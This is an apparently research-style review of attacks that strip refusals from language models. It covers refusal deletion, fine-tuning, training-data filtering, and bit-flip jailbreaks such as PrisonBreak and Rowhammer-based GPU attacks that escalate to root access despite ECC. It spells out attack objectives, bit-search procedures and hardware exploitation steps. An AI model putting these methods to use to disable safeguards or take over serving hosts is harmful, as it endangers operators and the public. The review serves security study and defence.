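On the BeaverTails set of harmful requests, deletion raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% on the SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 13% to 85% on the unprotected model. These figures overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 different edits and counted a request as successful if any of the edited models answered it harmfully. But a single edit, chosen in advance using other requests, still had a 58% success rate on the SEAM version.

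TAR did better in this test. Its rate rose from 5% to 26% with all 96 edits, while a single edit raised it only to 6%. The protected model had again lost much of its general ability, scoring 47% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, compared with 68% for the unprotected model. The protection also varied widely between experiments. In a separate comparison, deletion succeeded against TAR 83% of the time on the same Llama model and 76% of the time on a small Gemma model from Google.

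Defenders can also simulate deletion during training. Kuo and colleagues did this and cut the success rate of deletion on the Llama model from 99% to 65%, but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%. Combining the new method with TAR resulted in success rates of 67% for deletion and 43% for fine-tuning. These are improvements, but an attacker who can try again after every failure would still get most of what they wanted.

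### Keeping the knowledge out

All of these defences try to protect the model's refusals but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so a thief only has to restore access to it. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge after pretraining, but they have mostly just hidden it. In the experiments by Che and colleagues described earlier, tampering recovered nearly all of the hazardous biology knowledge that the best of these methods had seemed to erase.

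The alternative is never to teach the model the dangerous material. An attacker who steals such a model has to supply the missing knowledge by finding the right documents and training on enough of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

The researchers filtered the training text in up to two stages. A program first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from technical papers on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents did not, and went straight into the training set. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about dangerous topics. This second stage can keep ordinary biology texts that happen to mention pathogens. The strictest version skipped it and removed everything the first stage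 had caught, about 8% of the documents used in the main part of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this attack for the full 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

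O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run the first hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect getting good training data to be harder. The attack used 24,453 technical documents from a research project on hazardous knowledge, whose datasets and tests together cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That could stop a lone criminal, but a government able to steal a leading laboratory's model could easily pay for the data and might already employ the experts.

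### How much further training does it take?

Other experiments suggest that filtered knowledge can come back much sooner. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing individual medical tokens as well as whole documents, because a page about something else can still contain a useful medical sentence. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

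A thief would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge, because the stolen model already has a good command of language and the thief can train it on medical text alone. Rathi and Radford therefore also counted the tokens of medical text that each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

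Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same measure and looked for a way to slow the attack. They removed medical documents that made up 20% of the training text. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to undo filtering alone, and 2.09 million when the suppression was added.

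Both numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two studies measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the attacked model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which was itself small and not very knowledgeable. A model can improve at this by learning the articles' style and common vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialist questions, which requires particular facts. Their target was also much narrower than medicine. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to how long filtering keeps specialist knowledge from an attacker, but it comes from one subject and one size of model.

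It is also unclear whether larger models are better protected. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their original training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the training needed to undo suppression was more than five times as great for the largest model as for the smallest. But the largest model had about nine times as much original training, so the further training fell from roughly 0.017% of the original amount to 0.010%. Glarou and Jaggi warn that their results may not extend to bigger models or to genuinely hazardous knowledge.

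### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A thief may be able to get around data filtering without training the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly on their own but well when the prompt included the abstract. They could still understand and use a technical passage without having learned the facts in training. A filter that removed this ability would make the model useless.

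Circuit breaking helped here. Models with both defences often failed to use the abstract even though it contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstract, and someone who has stolen the weights can do the same.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need the model to find a harmful fact that is easy to look up. The model adds more when it connects many sources or explains a difficult procedure to a beginner, and more capable models are probably better at both. Filtering should therefore work best when the missing material is secret or scattered.

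The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted customers. Someone who stole only the weights would not get that knowledge. An intruder who had taken over the serving stack might also reach the database, so the company would have to protect it separately.

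Filtering also can't replace refusal training, because many harmful requests, such as writing abuse or a fraudulent email, need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, and much less well for general tendencies. If so, the ability to write malicious software would be hard to filter out, because much of it comes from ordinary programming.

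The two methods can at least work together, since a model ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, those that had never seen the medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained on document-filtered data did worse and also refused many harmless requests.

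### What is known about the largest models

Fine-tuning has removed refusals from models of every size researchers have tried, including open models with 70 billion parameters and, through the developers' own fine-tuning services, some of the leading closed models of 2024. Nobody appears to have published a test on the stolen or freely editable weights of a current frontier model. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra is indirect evidence, since it shows that a model of that class can work well without refusals. Frontier models may have stronger refusals than the models in these studies, but there is no sign that further training could not remove them.

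Much less is known about filtering the training data of frontier models. The largest models in these experiments, from O'Brien and colleagues, had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of their size. Several leading developers have said they filter dangerous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the companies had removed or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much dangerous knowledge a thief would find in a frontier model's weights.

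Developers could answer part of this question by removing a model's refusals and measuring what it can then do, as OpenAI does with its helpful-only version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading developers of open-weight models were running thorough tests of this kind, although anyone can edit their models. For closed models, such a test gives a better estimate of the harm a theft would do than any refusal rate, which helps developers decide how much effort to put into preventing one.

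## How few changed bits in a running model switch off its refusals?

An attacker who shares a server with a model may have no permission to write to its memory, and may be able to corrupt only a few bits of it through a hardware fault. In *PRISONBREAK*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) made each of ten open models answer most harmful requests by flipping between 5 and 25 bits.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

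Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a form of scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five the exponent and ten the digits. Coalson and colleagues give the example of −0.1094, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴.

The format adds 15 to each exponent before storing it, which avoids negative values. The exponent −4 is therefore stored as 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11011, which is 27, so the exponent becomes 27 − 15 = 12. The weight is now −1.75 × 2¹², or −7168. Flipping one of the digit bits instead might only have changed the weight to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, about −0.117.

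Most weights in a language model are small, so their top exponent bit is 0. For nearly any weight between −1 and 1, flipping that bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. The next exponent bit is 0 for weights smaller than about 0.008 in magnitude, and flipping it multiplies them by only 256.

A weight multiplies an input x, so changing the weight by Δw changes the result by x·Δw, and the same Δw has a larger effect when the input is larger. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced several single-bit failures in a small model, OPT-125M, to weights that all multiplied the same input. That input's values reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

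Most flips do little harm. When Liu and Chen flipped bits at random throughout the same model, at a rate of three in 10,000, they badly damaged it in only 26 of 500 trials. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can do far more damage. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) reduced Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77% to zero with one flip.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit can also make a model produce harmful text, such as a reply that "humans should be exterminated". But the flips that did this left the models with an average accuracy of about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. They are therefore poor evidence that one flip can turn off a model's refusals while leaving it competent enough to help someone commit a crime.

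### How PrisonBreak chooses the bits

PrisonBreak, the attack by Coalson and colleagues, begins with a search on the attacker's own copy of the model. In early experiments, the search aimed to make the model open its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". This failed because some models repeated "sure" endlessly, and others agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence.

The researchers therefore also rewarded the harmful content that should follow the opening. They had an uncensored open model write answers to a set of harmful requests, and searched for flips that would make those answers more probable. For n requests x, each with an answer y of m tokens, the search tries to minimise

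L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k e^(−(k−1)/(m−1)) log p_θ(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1))

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a harmful answer as the target and each token's loss multiplied by a weight. The weight falls from 1 for the first token to 0.37 for the last. The first tokens are weighted most heavily because a response that does not open with agreement is unlikely to reach the harmful part.

PrisonBreak has to reduce this loss by making large changes to a few weights, whereas fine-tuning would adjust a great many weights slightly. It calculates the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes, and uses it to pick the most influential weights in each layer. It then tries flipping bits in those weights and measures the loss again. If a flip makes the model noticeably worse at answering 100 harmless prompts, the search rejects it and moves to the next candidate.

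The search keeps one flip, recalculates everything, and then looks for another. It can't pick all the bits at once because each flip changes the effect of the next, so two flips that each help the attacker on their own may not help together.

Finding 25 bits to flip in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have taken about 177 days on one Nvidia A40 GPU, and shortcuts reduced that to about nine days. The attacker does this work before touching the victim's server. Anyone attacking another copy of the same public model could start from the same list of bits.

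### Results on ten open models

The ten models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2 families. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading models. In the main experiments, the researchers simulated the flips by changing the bits in software, which assumes that an attacker can flip any bit.

They tested the models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used a classifier to judge the answers. The average attack success rate rose from 9% to 90%, and the final rates for individual models ranged from 80% to 98%. Average accuracy on a set of general tests fell by only 2.3 points. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell more, by 5.6 points on average and 12 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so an operator who tracked it might notice something wrong.

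Before the attack, Llama 2 7B refused more reliably than any of the other models, giving harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests. Flipping ten bits raised that to 62.9%, with a sudden jump at the sixth flip, and flipping 25 raised it to 86.8%.

Coalson and colleagues also tried deleting the refusal direction from the same models. This had an average success rate of 80% but changed between 0.7 and 23.4 billion weights per model, far too many to alter through memory faults.

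Larger models were no safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 98% after 18 flips. Extra safety training helped slightly at best. The Vicuna models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 flips, while the others, which had also been trained on human or automated preferences between answers, needed 13 to 25. Coalson and colleagues credit the additional training for the difference, but the ranges overlap and the model families differ in other ways, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

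PrisonBreak does not seem to work by removing the refusal direction. In one of the Vicuna models, harmful requests produced nearly as much activity along that direction after the attack as before it. About 28% of the chosen bits were in the value projections, the parts of each attention layer that determine what information it passes on. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips may strengthen the model's tendency to respond while leaving its recognition of harmful requests mostly intact.

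### Attacking a model whose weights are private

The search requires a copy of the weights, but those of a close relative of the target may be enough. Coalson and colleagues found the bits in one model and then flipped the bits at the same positions in another. Flips chosen on a version of Tulu 3 from before its final alignment training had a 70% success rate on the finished model. Flips chosen on Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, had a 49% success rate on Llama 2's own chat model.

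The method failed between less closely related models. Flips from an older Vicuna, built on a different base model, raised the newer Vicuna's rate of harmful answers only from 18.2% to 19.5%. Flips from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate only from 13.8% to 16.4%.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that read images as well as text. Developers often build these models on top of a public language model. Flipping bits chosen using the language model alone cut the combined model's accuracy by at least half, but the experiment did not measure refusals.

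A company that fine-tunes a public model therefore gets limited protection from keeping its own version secret. A closed model with no public relative is a harder target, because the attacker would probably have to steal its weights first. An attacker with the stolen weights could already run an uncensored copy, so the reason to flip bits in the original would be to change the answers other people receive.

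### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Coalson and colleagues tested four low-overhead defences, each on three models. Without a defence, the bit flips had an average success rate of 87% to 89% on these models.

Ranger, which limits the model's activations to the range seen on normal text, made no difference. Language models sometimes produce very large activations in ordinary use, so the limits were probably too loose to catch the attack.

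Weight clipping worked much better. Before each answer, it forces every weight back into its layer's original range, so it would raise a weight of −7168 to the layer's original minimum. This cut the attack's success rate to 9.6%, about the same as for the unaltered models. The researchers then searched for flips that keep weights within the limits, and the rate rose to 70%.

The single-bit attack by Guo and colleagues shows that a damaging flip can stay within those limits. Suppose a layer's weights range from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its top exponent bit gives 32,768, which clipping would correct, but flipping its sign bit gives −0.5, which is within the range. The flip that destroyed Qwen3-14B's accuracy also stayed within its layer's normal range.

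SafeDecoding fine-tunes a safer version of the model and uses it to favour safer tokens. This cut the success rate to 41.5%, but an attacker who searched for flips in the fine-tuned version raised the rate back to 86%. Intention Analysis instructs the model to consider what the user is trying to do before answering. This cut the rate to 7.8%, below the rate for the unaltered models, but it rose to 88.7% when the researchers included that instruction in their search.

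Weight clipping was therefore the only one of the four that still clearly helped against an attacker who had prepared for it. The other three still have some value to an operator, because the attacker has to know which defence is running and repeat a search that may take days. But they are a weak basis for protecting a public service, because they work only while they are secret.

None of these tests used a separate safety classifier to check the model's output. Coalson and colleagues accept that checking output with other models is effective, and object mainly to the cost. The leading laboratories already run such checks, and bit flips in the main model would not affect a classifier on another machine.

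Two newer defences work on the stored weights. Liu and Chen's method mixes the model's inputs and adjusts the weights to compensate, so that no single weight multiplies an unusually large input. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, it slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and answer generation by 0.5% to 10%. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides an error-correcting code in the least important bits of the weights. After one attack reduced Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 70% to 37%, the code restored it to 70%.

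Both teams tested their methods against attacks that ruin a model's accuracy. Error correction should in principle repair a flipped bit whatever the attack's purpose, as long as the bit is in a protected layer. Spreading out the inputs is less certain to work against an attack on refusals, which may not depend on unusually large inputs.

### Models with smaller weights

Operators often quantize a model's weights, compressing them to 8 or 4 bits each, to save memory. This could make bit-flip attacks harder because an 8-bit integer has no exponent, so its value stays between −128 and 127 times a fixed scale whichever bit flips. A single flip can change the value by at most half of that range.

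Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested this on three small models released in 2024 and 2025. They used PrisonBreak's objective with a search adapted to each number format, and simulated all the flips. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench after 25 and 150 flips.

| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
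|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 86.8% / 84.9% | 79.2% / 93.1% | 91.8% / 86.8% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13.2% / 57.2% | 3.1% / 1.3% | 17.0% / 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 51.6% / 86.2% | 25.8% / 74.2% | 32.1% / 79.9% |
| 4-bit integer | 84.3% / 84.9% | 41.5% / 84.9% | 80.5% / 81.1% |

Both 8-bit formats made the attack considerably harder, while 4-bit integers gave little protection. The lack of an exponent can't fully explain the resistance, because 8-bit floating point has an exponent and resisted best. Coalson and colleagues also found an 8-bit integer version of one Vicuna model more resistant, with an attack success rate of 36.5% compared with about 90% for the floating-point versions.

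The exact percentages depend on the judge. Zahran and colleagues had three automated judges grade the same answers from the 4-bit Llama 3 8B after 13 flips, and they rated 35%, 52% and 73% of the answers harmful. The differences between formats are mostly too large to be explained by the choice of judge, but a gap of ten points between two models may mean little.

Quantization also does not repair a model that someone has already altered. When Zahran and colleagues jailbroke two 16-bit models and then compressed them to 8 bits, the jailbreak success rate barely changed. Compressing them to 4 bits reduced it from 85% to 40% on Llama 3.2 and from 87% to 62% on Phi-4-mini, probably because coarse rounding disturbs the altered weights. Operators should therefore check a downloaded model file before compressing it.

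A quantized model still keeps some numbers in a more precise format, including the scale factors. Each scale factor affects a whole group of weights, so corrupting one can change every weight in the group. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack on such high-precision numbers that doesn't require knowing the model's weights. Liu and Chen's defence doesn't cover these numbers.

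### Flips that change only some answers

An attacker may prefer a model that behaves normally except on one subject, because a few test prompts are enough to catch a model that answers every harmful request.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (*TFL*, 2026) made three models give false answers to two chosen questions: who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The attack raises the probability of the chosen false answer and penalises bit flips that harm performance on an unrelated test.

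Getting plausible false answers, such as Mount Chimborazo for the mountain, took 3 to 14 bit flips. Making Qwen3-8B give two made-up answers unrelated to the questions took 32. Locking the model's final layer, where the search had first looked for bits, didn't prevent the attack, but it raised the number of flips Qwen3-8B needed from 3 to 5 in 16-bit form and from 4 to 17 in 8-bit form.

TFL seems to have damaged Llama 3.1 8B's recall of facts beyond those the attack targeted. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 36% or 37% after the TFL flips, compared with 61% or 67% after 50 flips chosen by PrisonBreak, which doesn't try to change any particular fact.

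The experiment also didn't involve refusals. A similar search could perhaps make a model comply with one kind of harmful request while still refusing all others, which would be much harder to detect than PrisonBreak. Attackers who can write to the weights freely already have methods for this, but TFL doesn't establish that a few bit flips would be enough.

In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped bits to change the opinions models express. They made Llama-3.2-3B favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi by flipping 12 bits, and in a second experiment made models cast doubt on climate science. They counted a trial as a success if the answer's tone shifted by more than a set amount. Across three models, the success rate was 63% to 85% for the brands and 59% to 81% for the factual topics. Unaltered models passed the same threshold 9% to 15% of the time through ordinary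 variation.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the three models, shifted least. The change in Llama-3.2-3B was narrow, leaving its general abilities and its tone towards 14 other brands almost the same. The researchers appear to have made all the changes in software, so the results show what the flips would do but don't show that an attacker could produce them.

No refusal benchmark would detect this attack, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about soft drinks. *Asking Forever* (2026) describes a different attack, in which 25 flips make models prolong conversations. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents, and Liu and Chen note that flips can change which tools the model calls.

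### From simulated flips to a real GPU

A simulated attack can flip any bit in the model, but an attack on real memory can flip very few of them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates studies that assume perfect targeting from those that physically flip bits, and places PrisonBreak in the physical group.

Coalson and colleagues ran their physical test on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. They scanned part of the memory and found ten bits they could flip. Only two of these were in the right place to change the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1.

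Those two vulnerable places were enough, because the researchers moved different weights into them in turn and flipped a bit in each. They restricted the search to weights they could attack this way, so the bits they found were less effective than those in the simulation. The table compares the results for the five models they tested, with the number of flips in brackets.

| Model | Success, simulated | Success on the A6000 | Accuracy lost on the A6000 |
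|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 94.3% (5) | 91.2% (19) | 2.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.5% (18) | 77.4% (20) | 2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.8% (20) | 70.4% (25) | 6.0 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.8% (13) | 81.1% (20) | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 93.1% (25) | 69.2% (24) | 2.4 points |

The attack was somewhat weaker on real hardware but still switched off most refusals in every model. This is the best evidence that a few memory faults can jailbreak a language model, much stronger than the evidence for the later attacks. Guo and colleagues did set up Rowhammer for TFL, but on ordinary computer memory, mainly in a desktop with older DDR3 memory, where they found about 5.5 million bits they could flip.

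The A6000 test also depended on conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker's program had to take turns with the model on the same GPU, and the platform had to move idle models out of GPU memory and back. ECC, which uses extra memory bits to repair or report flipped bits, was switched off. Coalson and colleagues say operators often leave it off because it can take up to 6% of the memory and slow the GPU by as much as 10%. The flips last until the operator reloads the model from a clean file.

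## Can those bits be flipped on the hardware that serves large models?

Researchers have flipped bits in the memory of several Nvidia workstation cards, which companies use to serve small and medium-sized models. The largest models run on data-centre accelerators, which use a different type of memory, and nobody appears to have published a successful bit-flip attack on them.

### How Rowhammer works

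A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak a little faster. A program that activates one row often enough between refreshes can change a bit in a neighbouring row without permission to write there.

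Modern memory chips have a defence called target row refresh. The chip tracks which rows programs activate most often and gives the neighbours of those rows an extra refresh. But it can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate decoy rows to keep it from tracking the row next to the bits they want to flip.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They consistently flipped a known weak bit by hammering 17 or more rows, but never by hammering 16 or fewer. They concluded that the memory chip can track 16 rows in each of its banks, the blocks into which it is divided.

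Decoys use up time that the attacker could spend on the target. The A6000 refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and GPUHammer could make about 393,000 activations in that time. Split equally among 24 rows, that is about 16,400 each, and the weakest bits needed about 12,300 to flip. This small margin helps explain why GPUHammer found only eight bits it could flip after hammering four banks for about 30 hours each.

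### Sharing a GPU with the victim

The attacker has to run a program on the GPU but doesn't need administrator rights. Sending prompts to the model is not enough, because the attacker needs precise control over which memory rows the GPU activates and when.

Some cloud providers let several customers take turns on one GPU, often for a quarter of a second at a time, and each customer's data can stay in memory between turns. Others run several customers' programs on the GPU at once. Either arrangement could put an attacker's data in the same memory bank as another customer's model weights.

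The attacker also has to get the victim's weights into a row with a weak bit. Lin and colleagues did this by freeing a piece of memory that contained such a bit just before the victim's program allocated memory. The memory manager they tested reuses freed memory immediately, so it assigned that piece to the victim's program.

The researchers used the method on five image-recognition models. Two of the eight weak bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, where a flip does the most damage. The researchers moved the victim's data around at random, up to 50 times, and kept the most damaging result, rather than choosing which weight to corrupt. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%.

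This sort of random damage only ruins a model. On the same type of card, PrisonBreak needed about 20 flips in carefully chosen weights to remove a model's refusals.

### From one flipped bit to the whole of GPU memory

An attacker can avoid most of that work by flipping a bit in a page table instead of a weight. Page tables translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical locations, and they keep each program out of the others' memory. Nvidia GPUs store these tables in the same memory as ordinary data.

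Suppose an entry in the attacker's own page table points to page 20, or 10100 in binary. Flipping the second digit gives 11100, which is page 28. If page 28 contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can now edit that table like ordinary data. By changing its entries, the attacker can read and write any page in GPU memory.

Two teams working independently announced attacks of this kind in April 2026. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) targets the page tables, and *GeForge* (Wan) targets the directory that points to them. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000.

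Both attacks could then take over the host, the computer that contains the GPU, but only if its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

A third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even with the IOMMU on. Nvidia's driver runs on the host with high privileges and accepts some messages from the GPU without checking them properly. The researchers altered those messages in the part of host memory that the GPU is allowed to use, which corrupted the driver and gave them root access (full administrative control).

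Using attacks that stayed within the GPU, researchers copied a language model's weights out of the memory of a running inference server and, in 44 of 1,000 attempts, stole secret keys from another program.

In another experiment, they altered cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that performs much of a model's arithmetic. Removing one branch, an instruction that chooses what the program does next, cut the accuracy of all five image models they tested to about 0.1%. Running time changed by less than 7%. The weights stayed intact, so an operator who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

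None of these experiments removed a model's refusals. But one bit flip in a page table could let an attacker edit the weights directly, including with the methods people use on stolen copies.

### Why error correction fails at three flips

GPUBreach, like PrisonBreak and the other attacks so far, worked only with ECC off. Nvidia recommended turning it on, and until August 2026 no published GPU attack had worked with it on. But many operators had not followed the advice. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out workstation cards with ECC off by default.

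The usual form of ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A toy version stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the chip stores 0000 and some of its bits then flip:

- After one flip it may hold 0001. The nearest valid word is 0000, so the hardware restores the right value.
- After two flips it may hold 0011, which is equally far from both valid words. The hardware can only report an error.
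- After three flips it may hold 0111. The nearest valid word is now 1111, so the hardware "corrects" the last bit and returns the wrong value without an alarm.

Real codes use far fewer extra bits but follow the same principle. Any two valid words differ in at least four bits, so after k flips the stored word is k bits from the original and at least 4 − k from every other valid word. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid word. After two, another valid word may be equally close. After three, another valid word may be only one bit away, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit and produces the wrong word.

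An attacker therefore needs three flips in the same protected block. Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but experiments suggest that the blocks on these cards are 16 bytes long. With only eight known weak bits in four banks, there was almost no chance of finding three in one block.

### GPUThor

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made it possible by flipping far more bits. Earlier attacks had used most of their activations on decoys. An attacker couldn't just repeat requests for the target row, because the GPU merges repeated requests into one activation. The researchers found a way to prevent this merging. They also found that the chip gives threatened rows their extra refresh only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps for heavier hammering.

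With these changes, GPUThor could activate the target row about 110,000 times between ordinary refreshes, nine times the number needed to flip the weakest bits. The table shows the results for four banks on each of four cards, all with ECC off. It counts double and triple flips within 16-byte blocks.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
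|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | about 72,000 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | about 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | about 377,000 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | about 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The best-known attack on ordinary computer memory has reached about 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks much safer by comparison. On an A6000 with ECC off, the time needed to take over the host fell from nearly 22 hours to about a minute.

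The 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with ECC off, so they don't show how ECC would have responded. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three did not let them enable ECC. The attack caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that the hardware silently turned into a wrong value.

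Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. At about one error an hour, these stoppages are already an effective way to disrupt a service. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

An attacker can also exploit detected errors, because the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, and until then the attacker's program can still use a corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack. The researchers used this method to gain root access to the host in under a millisecond, provided the IOMMU was off.

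The silent error was more useful to the attacker because nothing crashed. It led to root access even with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. Finding suitable bits without setting off alarms took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

This is convincing evidence that ECC is not a complete defence, but the strongest result depends on one triple flip on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root access on all four cards with ECC on, which is more than the researchers demonstrated. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since it had both triple flips in the first experiment.

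ECC should still stop an attacker from removing refusals the way PrisonBreak does. It would correct a single flipped bit in a block, and two flipped bits in the same block would crash the GPU. An attacker would do better to corrupt one page table, take over the host and change the model from there.

### Attacking the processor instead of the GPU

The server's main processor, which has its own memory, also helps produce every answer. Many services use a just-in-time compiler, which prepares fast versions of the model's computation while the service is running. The processor chooses which version to use and sends the work to the GPU. vLLM does this by default, using the compiler in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

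*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to flip one bit in the code that makes these choices. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model but doesn't need access to the GPU's memory. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the vulnerable code is part of PyTorch, which is open source.

The researchers identified 36,861 branches in the relevant code, ranked them by how likely they were to affect inference, and tested the most promising. Five could corrupt the model's output, and ten could slow the model down. They then carried out the attack with real memory faults on four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the branch, the model either produced gibberish or gave exactly the same answers 97 to 125 times more slowly.

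The attack leaves the weights and the GPU's own code untouched, and two existing defences against bit flips failed to stop it. A refusal benchmark would also miss the version that delays responses, since the model would still give every refusal, only late. Wang and colleagues did not try to make a model answer harmful requests. If a safety classifier runs on the same machine, a similar flip could perhaps make the service ignore the classifier's output, but nobody seems to have tested this.

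### Memory in data-centre accelerators

The successful GPU attacks were all on cards with GDDR6 memory, mostly workstation cards from Nvidia's 2020 Ampere generation. The accelerators that serve the largest models, such as Nvidia's H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another.

GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, an older data-centre accelerator with HBM. GPUThor, despite much heavier hammering, found none on an A30, which also uses HBM. It also found none on a card with GDDR6X memory or on several with GDDR6, including the A10 and cards from Nvidia's newer Ada generation. So GDDR6 memory alone does not make a card vulnerable to the current attacks.

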